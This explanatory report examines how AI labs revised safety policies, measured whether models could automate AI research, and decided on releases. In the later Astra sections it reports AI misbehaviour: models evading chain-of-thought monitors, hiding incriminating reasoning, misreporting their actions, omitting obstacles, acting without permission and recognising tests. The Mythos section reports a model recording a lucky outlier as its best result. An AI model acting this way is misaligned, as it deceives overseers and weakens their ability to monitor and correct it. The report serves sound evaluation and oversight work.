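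Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, so it was not a sudden response to one model. Asked why Anthropic had not waited until the last possible moment, he answered that it might come fairly soon, and that abandoning the rule then would look worse. Critics can take this as an admission that the company removed the rule because it was about to matter. Karnofsky thinks the rule was already distorting the company's work every day because everyone expected to abandon it.

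Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and any change required board approval. But in the first version, it said it expected most updates to be incremental, and expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote added that if other companies' models pose a danger, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The second version had a broader exception, for cases where a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not invoke either exception. It argued in version 3.0 that a pause might leave less careful developers in the lead, and conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

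Anthropic therefore withdrew its commitment before it came due, based on a forecast about its rivals. It did so openly, but people who had relied on the commitment still lost it. GovAI reports that some of them lost trust in Anthropic, which had failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. GovAI was at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and it preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. It also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards.

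### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic defined this threshold in three ways within five months. In February 2026 it asked whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Some readers were unsure whether that meant doubling progress itself or only researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that progress itself must be double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. In July the company added that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate it has actually seen without such help.

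Suppose the fastest past growth in effective compute was ninefold a year, but chips have become scarce and growth without AI tools would slow to threefold. If AI doubles the pace, the company fits two years of threefold growth into one. Effective compute still grows ninefold (3 × 3 = 9), so an outsider would see no change. This meets the April wording, because progress is twice what it would have been without AI. The July wording also requires double the fastest past pace, which would be 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9 = 81), so the company falls far short.

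| Yearly growth without AI help | Actual yearly growth | Doubling under April wording? | Doubling under July wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes | Yes |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | Yes | No |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | Yes | No |

Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet in a second way. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, but in July that acceleration had to seem likely.

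Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If AI help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue unchanged. This reason is coherent, and the new comparison is also more practical because a company can measure its past progress.

The drawback of the July wording is that the warning comes later. If the chip shortage in the example ended, growth without AI help would return to ninefold, and AI help would double that pace to 81-fold. Progress would speed up sharply even if the AI tools had not improved any further. A company using the April wording would already have recognised the doubling, while one using the July wording would have to foresee the end of the shortage or wait for progress to speed up.

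The July change looks less like a simple loosening when compared with February's wording, which also used a historical rate. Steady ninefold growth would not have counted as a doubling under that wording either. If Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid meeting it, the benefit was brief, since Anthropic declared it met four months later. However, METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already met it.

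By then, crossing the threshold had much lighter consequences. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security against theft by state-level attackers before training or deploying a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Under version 3.4, it had to pursue security research and other safety goals. Karnofsky had predicted that staff would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer triggered excessive penalties. The November declaration fits that prediction, but it also fits the critics' view that Anthropic acknowledged the capability only after removing the main consequence of doing so.

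### Amendments that tightened the rules

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Version 3.0 required risk reports that also cover some models used only internally. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also finished its project to find ways around its own safety filters almost three months early, which is some evidence that it doesn't let every safety goal slip.

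Some updates strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In July 2026, Anthropic promised to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. In the same update, it promised the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

The May 2026 change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons also had mixed effects. In April, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May version brought more weapons into scope by including those comparable to COVID-19, but it required the model to be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, which is a harder test to meet.

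Most of the changes that clearly tightened the rules give outsiders or overseers more information, while the clearest loosening relaxed what a company must do before it continues. Better information can restrain a company through embarrassment or regulation, but it does not stop a training run as Anthropic's first policy could.

### Correction or convenience?

A count of amendments can't show by itself whether the changes were honest corrections. A company that learns from experience will find some rules too strict and others too lax. If both errors were equally common, the chance that five independent corrections would all loosen the rules would be 1 in 32, so a long run of changes in one direction would be suspicious. But Anthropic deliberately made its first tests cautious, and honest correction of cautious rules should loosen them more often than not.

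Researchers could learn more by comparing how often companies revise rules that are about to bind with how often they revise rules that are still far from binding. A company that changes its rules because of poor measurement should revise both kinds at similar rates, while one that changes them for convenience should mostly revise those its next model is likely to trigger. Researchers would need internal test results and draft amendments with dates, and companies rarely publish either.

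An unreliable test is a good reason to replace the test or widen the margin, but it doesn't by itself justify removing the pause that the test would trigger. The measurement problem explains Anthropic's October 2024 changes fairly well, because the company stopped claiming a precision it lacked and kept its promise to pause. It explains Version 3.0 less well, because that version removed the pause, and Anthropic needed its separate arguments about rivals and governments to justify doing so.

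Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a sound procedure for telling justified rule changes from convenient ones, because the company had to stop training before it could revise a test. Stopping delays a company whether or not its reasons are good, so it gains less from a convenient change. No entry in Anthropic's change log describes a pause in training while the company revised a rule.

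## How did Anthropic conclude that its models could not yet automate AI research?

Anthropic reached this conclusion three times between February and August 2026, first for Claude Opus 4.6, then for Claude Mythos Preview, and then for all its models together. Its automated tests became less useful during this period, and it relied more and more on its own staff's judgment of what the models could do. The February judgment is the best documented, because METR obtained the questions Anthropic had asked its staff and published a detailed criticism of them.

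Under the policy in force in early February, Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 was far enough below the entry-level researcher threshold.

### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic had relied on what it calls rule-out evaluations. Staff give the model tasks that a competent AI researcher could do, such as making a program run faster or training a small model. A model that fails lacks an ability that researchers need, so it can't replace them. Once a model passes, the tests are much less informative, because research also involves choosing problems and working for weeks without clear instructions.

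In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal test suite. On another suite it scored 0.613, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.6, which the suite's designer had set by judgment. The model still had room to improve on one public software benchmark, where it solved about 21 of 45 hard problems.

A score of 0.613 removes one reason for thinking that a model can't replace a researcher, but it doesn't show that the model can. Anthropic still needed positive evidence that it couldn't, so it surveyed its employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), objected that the company had relied on a staff survey to release the model once its methods for ruling out the capability stopped working. He still thought that releasing the model was correct and that other companies' procedures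 were worse.

### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it keep notes, run programs and work through long tasks. The question called for a forecast because the improved tools and scaffolding did not yet exist and could not be tested. Anthropic included infrastructure and maintenance staff as well as researchers to make the group more representative. Some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of the model.

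Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reached that result.

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is Anthropic's label for its next safety level. Respondents read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The line mentioned both outcomes, but employees could also see from it what a "yes" might mean for their employer. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and opening line might encourage answers that ruled the level out, and that the table's label might lead people to understate the model's abilities. It classed the wording as a minor issue.

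METR considered the answer options a more significant problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance had to give the same answer. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported a unanimous "no". A company that must show its model is well below a threshold needs to distinguish a 1% chance from a 40% chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

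The sample was also small. If about 18% of the whole staff would answer "yes", a random sample of 15 employees would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. So even if all 15 answer "no", a "yes" share of up to about 18% remains plausible.

Five of the 16 did not answer "unlikely" at first, and Anthropic contacted them by direct message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the technical report it published with the model, says that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure here, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

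Anthropic followed up only with the five employees who answered "yes", so it could not have found mistakes among the other 11. Some of those 11 may have imagined a harder threshold than the real one, such as replacing a senior researcher, and answered "unlikely" by mistake. Others might have raised their estimates after more reflection. An employee who imagined an easier threshold and still answered "unlikely" would say the same about the real one, so correcting that misunderstanding would not have changed the answer.

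One of the five never answered the intended question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a "no". In METR's more accurate version of the result, 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" when it reported the question, which made the finding sound slightly stronger. METR dropped both points from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the errors. METR (2026) published both versions on 8 May and recommended reading the original.

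METR doubted surveys of this kind more generally. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately, especially when guessing how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools.

The employees' comments are better evidence than the count. The employees said that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week-long ambiguous task, did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. An entry-level researcher has to do all of this, and other users can check whether the model fails at it.

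### Why METR agreed anyway

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it called the evidence in the Risk Report "inadequate to establish this", and wrote that with only that evidence it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic privately supplied further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough. METR agreed because of its own testing of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

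That outside evidence emerged after the release, so it could not have supported Anthropic's decision in February. The forecast appears to have been right, but Anthropic had weaker grounds for it than METR had in May. Labs also cannot rely on such evidence when deciding whether to release future models, because it comes from months of public use after release.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning that a better survey would not have closed. A model that can't replace a researcher might still speed up AI progress enormously, for example by running all the experiments, writing all the code and analysing all the results while people choose the direction of the research. So although METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, it was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields.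 METR thought this was probably right but needed an explicit argument.

### Mythos Preview and the judgment of one officer

In April 2026 Anthropic had to make the same judgment about a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model beat the best human performance on all the automated research tasks the company had previously used to rule out danger. Anthropic published some of the scores for comparison but did not use them for its decision.

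Anthropic surveyed 18 employees this time. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, but it published the answers without holding one, which was a fairer procedure than February's.

The results also suggest that the survey was a crude measure of capability. Before the follow-up, five of 16 employees (31%) had declined to call replacement unlikely for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, at most five of 18 (28%) gave comparable answers. The samples are too small and the wording too different for a firm comparison, but a good measure should have risen clearly between the two models.

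Anthropic said its main reason was that employees had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company described this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It conceded that the basis for the judgment was hard to explain to outsiders, because the model did so well on any task defined precisely enough to serve as a formal test.

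Anthropic therefore published examples of the model's failures. In one, an employee asked the model to check its facts when writing a tutorial, then caught four factual errors in it. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. But Anthropic selected the examples to illustrate its conclusion, so outsiders can't use them to estimate how often the model fails.

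Anthropic held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Two months earlier, it had admitted that such assessments were becoming uncomfortably subjective. Later judgments relied on this one. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the new model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. If the stronger model can't automate research, the weaker one presumably can't either, but any error in the first judgment carries over to the second.

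### From faster staff to faster progress

By April, Anthropic's threshold would also be met if automation doubled the pace of AI progress. Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that this gain less than doubled the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to try out promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

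A simple model makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose that progress rises as a fixed power of productivity:

speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^e

If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. If e were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace.

| Gain in productivity | Speed-up if e = 0.19 | Speed-up if e = 0.5 |
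|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 8-fold | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 40-fold | 2.0 | 6.3 |

So the same survey answer can mean the company is well below the threshold or right at it, depending on a number nobody can measure directly. Anthropic's low figure is reasonable if computing power is the main constraint, but less so if AI also helps researchers discard bad ideas before using computing power on them.

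For the same reason, large increases in output are poor evidence of a doubling. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase and each engineer was producing eight times as much code. Code is only one input to research, and some of the additional code may add little.

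### Why the trend line needs a second forecast

Anthropic also looked directly for acceleration in its models' capabilities. It combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability index, adapting a method from the research group Epoch AI. It then plotted its best models' index scores by date and fitted two straight lines, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. The ratio of the two slopes measures the acceleration. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before the breakpoint and by 20 after it, the ratio would be 2.

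For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic warned that the model's score was very uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. Choosing different benchmarks could also change the result.

Even a precise ratio would not reveal how much AI had contributed. It compares present progress with past progress, while the threshold concerns the difference that AI makes now. Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast its models would be improving today without AI help. This is a counterfactual forecast, a prediction about a situation that never occurs. The calculation is:

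speed-up due to AI = slope ratio × (past pace ÷ present pace without AI help)

At a ratio of 1.86, AI has doubled progress only if the pace without it would have fallen to 93% of its past level or lower. At 4.3, AI has doubled progress unless human researchers alone would have raised the pace to more than 2.15 times its past level. The choice of breakpoint therefore determines how much of the speedup Anthropic must attribute to people to conclude that AI has not doubled progress.

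Anthropic attributed the acceleration to people. It interviewed the researchers involved, who said they had made the key advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. The explanation is plausible, since a good human idea can change a trend. But interviews are another form of staff report, and researchers may misremember how much a tool contributed to an idea.

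Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the trend line would not prove that Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. By the same reasoning, the trend can't rule out such a speedup, because Mythos Preview's effect will appear only in later models.

Anthropic argued that if overall progress has not accelerated, it can be reasonably sure that AI has not caused any acceleration. But a steady trend could also mean that AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as one caused by a chip shortage. Under the July wording of the threshold, a steady trend is enough to conclude that a model has not crossed it, but Anthropic would still need the counterfactual forecast to conclude that a model has.

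### The August assessment

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. By then its most capable model was one it called Model 2, which staff used internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it.

According to a summary carried by Webull (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. It had less confidence in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February.

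The report contained a new benchmark, CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff ran into and solved. Anthropic's stated bar for a model that could fully replace its research staff is 85%.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
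| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's bar for full replacement | 85% |

This is a clear improvement on the February survey. The problems come from real work, the models can fail, and outsiders can compare the next model's score with a published number. But Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so the scores understate the share of its past problems that the models can solve. For example, if Anthropic had removed 40 problems out of 100 (an invented figure) and Model 2 would have solved all of them, Model 2's 62.8% on the other 60 would correspond to about 78% of the full set. The 85% bar is meaningful only for this selection of problems.

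The benchmark also covers only part of a researcher's job. It tests whether a model can find the cause of a known problem, but not whether it can decide which problems are worth studying, so a model could reach 85% and still be a poor replacement for a researcher. A model could also speed up research dramatically while scoring well below 85%. METR had identified this gap in the February argument.

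Model 2 appears to be a bigger step up from Mythos 5 on CoBench than on the capability index. It scored 12.5 percentage points higher on CoBench, but Mowshowitz reports a lead of only 1.5 points on the index, which he equates with about a month of ordinary progress. He guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a broad range of general skills because it intended the model for internal work. If he is right, an index built from general benchmarks could miss gains in the skill that matters for automating AI research.

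The Opus models were roughly on the report's trend line for past progress, and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic again concluded that AI had not caused the jump. Mowshowitz found such a steady trend hard to reconcile with how much AI seemed to be helping. He considered whether progress was getting harder and AI was making up the difference, but thought this "feels like a stretch".

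He also reported that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers now thought the models might fully replace junior employees within several months. He still agreed with the company that its models could not replace all its researchers.

Anthropic also argued that a doubling of progress is an early warning. It is most worried about a far larger acceleration, equivalent to scaling up a thousandfold or much more within a year. On that view, narrowly misjudging the doubling would not bring the company close to a catastrophe, but the company would still lose some of the time the warning was supposed to provide.

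The other argument concerns incentives. A reader's comment on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it is "strongly incentivized" to have its models substitute for its technical staff, because talent is scarce. Anthropic would therefore probably notice if this became possible, so its continued need for researchers is some evidence that it hasn't. But the same incentive gives Anthropic a reason to keep using the models and to doubt that their help has become dangerous.

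### Applying the five tests

Anthropic made its forecast about Opus 4.6 before releasing the model to the public, but the danger from automated research arises mainly inside the company. The judgment on Mythos Preview relied on extensive internal use, so much of the evidence came after Anthropic had decided to allow that use. By August the company was reviewing models before wide internal deployment, and it first tried Model 2 in a limited set of places with stronger controls. Mowshowitz notes that this early review was much shorter than the later one and relied mostly on older versions of the model.

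The entry-level threshold existed before Anthropic tested Opus 4.6. The company did not redefine it to fit the answers, but replaced it later that month. The 85% bar for CoBench became public with the first scores, so readers can only judge from later models whether Anthropic will stick to it.

The third test is whether any answer would have stopped the decision, and here the case is weak. Anthropic did not say how many "yes" answers from its 16 employees would have put Opus 4.6 over the threshold. Five "yes" answers did not change the outcome, and neither did one employee's view in April that Mythos Preview could already do the job. Not letting a single respondent decide is reasonable, but without a number fixed in advance, nobody can tell whether eight or ten would have been enough.

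In February, unwelcome answers received more scrutiny than welcome ones. Something similar happened in April, when employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first appeared, or different in kind. Early excitement often fades in this way, so the checks were sensible. But Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias, because nobody looked for cases where staff had underestimated the model's contribution.

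Outsiders checked the forecasts against later events. The three-month window for Opus 4.6 ended in May, and METR knew of no credible report that the model had substantially automated dangerous research. This supports the forecast, but nobody can grade the individual answers, because an employee who thought the probability was 45% and one who thought it was 1% would both have answered "below 50%". The August judgment has held up less well, because METR later doubted the July models and Anthropic itself declared in November that it had met the threshold.

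## In actual releases, which came first, the forecast or the decision?

In most of the well-documented cases since 2025, a company warned that a model might be dangerous and then released it with stronger safeguards, with limits on who could use it, or after a delay. A lab cancelled a planned launch in only one of the cases below. Press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe the opposite order, in which managers first set a launch date and staff then fitted safety tests into the time left.

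The table shows when forecasts and decisions became public. The internal dates may be weeks earlier.

| Model | Forecast made public | Decision made public | Direction of forecast | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 2024 | May 2024 | Reassuring | Released it on the planned date |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | By June 2025 | March 2025 (trial version) | Warning | Released it and sped up work on safeguards |
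| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Warning | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Warning | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's first model treated as High in cybersecurity | December 2025 | February 2026 | Warning | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | Warning | Gave access only to selected companies |
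| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Warning | Paused some work, then released it with limits |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 14 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Low risk | Used it internally, with no plan to release it |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Warning | Cancelled the release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | Warning | Released it with stronger safeguards |

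### Warnings that changed the safeguards

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, the level below Critical in its framework. A model at this level could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had reduced the risks enough. Its o3 model was still below the threshold, but OpenAI had already put early versions of the planned safeguards on it so staff could find faults before the safeguards became essential.

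Twenty-nine days later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for its users, and treated it as High. The company wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The June warning was a good planning forecast because it named a capability before the launch and gave staff a reason to build the safeguards in time. But the launch depended on a second prediction, that the safeguards would stop dangerous uses, which is much harder to check from outside. In June, an OpenAI official described the standard for catching such uses as "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

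Anthropic had done something similar with Claude Opus 4. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan for the safeguards it would need at its next safety level. Filters would check users' requests and the model's answers in real time, slower systems would look for misuse the filters had missed, and staff would quickly fix newly discovered ways around them. Anthropic put these safeguards into use seven months later, when it released Opus 4 without being able to rule out the danger. That uncertainty led it to strengthen the protections against misuse, and the approaching launch probably contributed to its narrower standard for protection against theft.

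Treating a model as dangerous without proof eases the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, because staff can admit uncertainty without stopping the launch. But once the safeguards exist, the uncertainty no longer delays anything, and the company may have little reason to find out how dangerous the model is.

OpenAI repeated the pattern in cybersecurity. In December 2025 it warned that its coming models might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in that field. By July it was treating all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but it judged that none had reached the top level in cybersecurity.

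Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a comparable case. In a June 2025 technical report, Google disclosed that the model had passed its alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google thought revisions over the next few months might reach that level, and it sped up its work on safeguards. The alert helped Google prepare for later models, but it could not have influenced whether the public got access to this one, because a trial version had been publicly available since March.

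### The Astra slowdown

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is the clearest case of a forecast that slowed development. After several days of tests, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The short gap makes it less likely that staff shaped the forecast to fit a decision managers had already made.

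OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of the model with tools, including in training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

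Some of the slowdown was a response to a security incident rather than a forecast. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems that summer. OpenAI responded to its own by pausing some reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks. It further restricted work with Astra because of the forecast about that model, and on 18 August it reported that a significant number of the affected workloads were still on hold.

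| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Warned that Astra might be Critical and paused some internal work with it |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a first group of organisations |

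OpenAI's framework had left it unclear whether a forecast alone would trigger the halt to development required at the Critical level. In August, OpenAI stopped the work that failed the new requirements but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

The forecast affected when and how OpenAI would release Astra, but probably not whether it would. Three days after the warning, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release the model. The release came 27 days after the warning, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay because OpenAI had not announced a launch date.

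OpenAI gave substantial evidence for the Critical rating. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, staff built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. OpenAI said it was disclosing both to the software's maintainers, who could confirm that part of the account.

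The same announcement contained the judgment that allowed the release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get the general version within days.

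Part of the evidence was an explicit forecast. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the model's developers or users don't want. Staff simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often a monitor flagged its behaviour. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

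A simulation like this can produce unwelcome results before anyone outside is at risk, which makes it more useful than a staff survey. But the result only compares Astra with an older model, Sol. If Astra misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much damage each time (an invented figure), the expected damage rises by 50%. OpenAI would also need an absolute limit to show that the remaining risk is low.

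OpenAI also published a finding that weakened its own case. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded the monitors when staff instructed it to. OpenAI released the model even though it was relying on those monitors as a second layer of protection. It argued that these results came largely from tests in which staff had told Astra to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. This argument is reasonable, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem, but at least one unwelcome result did not stop the launch.

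### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The company cancelled the launch on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

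OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence in the recent record that a safety judgment can stop a release. OpenAI had already set a launch date, but it cancelled the release after the model failed tests of honesty and obedience, and chose to put its effort into later models. A dangerous-capability threshold would not have required the cancellation, because the problem was the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards even though that model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

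The cancellation came during a wider slowdown. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing cases of its AI agents exceeding their instructions. The company may therefore have judged GPT-6.1 Astra more strictly than it would have a few months earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of the safety results. OpenAI rated the new model Critical in cybersecurity, as it had GPT-6 Astra, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more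 signs of recognising when it was being tested.

OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about its actions. GPT-6.2 Astra was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra in one respect. The two failings may differ enough to justify opposite decisions, since failing to mention an obstacle can be much less serious than lying about an action. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have been much better at staying within its instructions. To check, a reader would need both models' scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI required. Jain's public explanation that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify what the bar was or whether it was the same in November.

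Mowshowitz is sceptical of similar scores even when they are accurate. He expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and the stakes to rise as models become more capable, so he thinks a model that only matches its predecessor's score is probably less safe in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra lends his concern some support, because it was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

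In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the cancellation, but his main objection is that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same authority let OpenAI approve its next launch alone in November.

### Anthropic's restricted and unreleased models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could exploit software flaws as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). This kept most possible attackers away from the model while those companies used it to find and fix their own flaws. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Anthropic's concern about cyberattacks therefore delayed the wider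 release and changed the form of the model it released.

Anthropic announced the model and the restriction together, so the dates do not show whether the forecast or the decision came first inside the company. The decision to restrict access is better evidence, because a company that had already decided on a normal launch would have had little use for a forecast that justified turning most customers away.

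Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. If so, Anthropic did not withhold the model because of a forecast. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Not releasing a model is a strong safeguard against misuse by the public, but it does very little about the risk that AI speeds up its own development, because the model is already in use inside the company, where that would happen.

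### When the launch date came first

The best-known case of the decision coming first is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risk to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Staff had about a week for the tests. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the time was short but sufficient.

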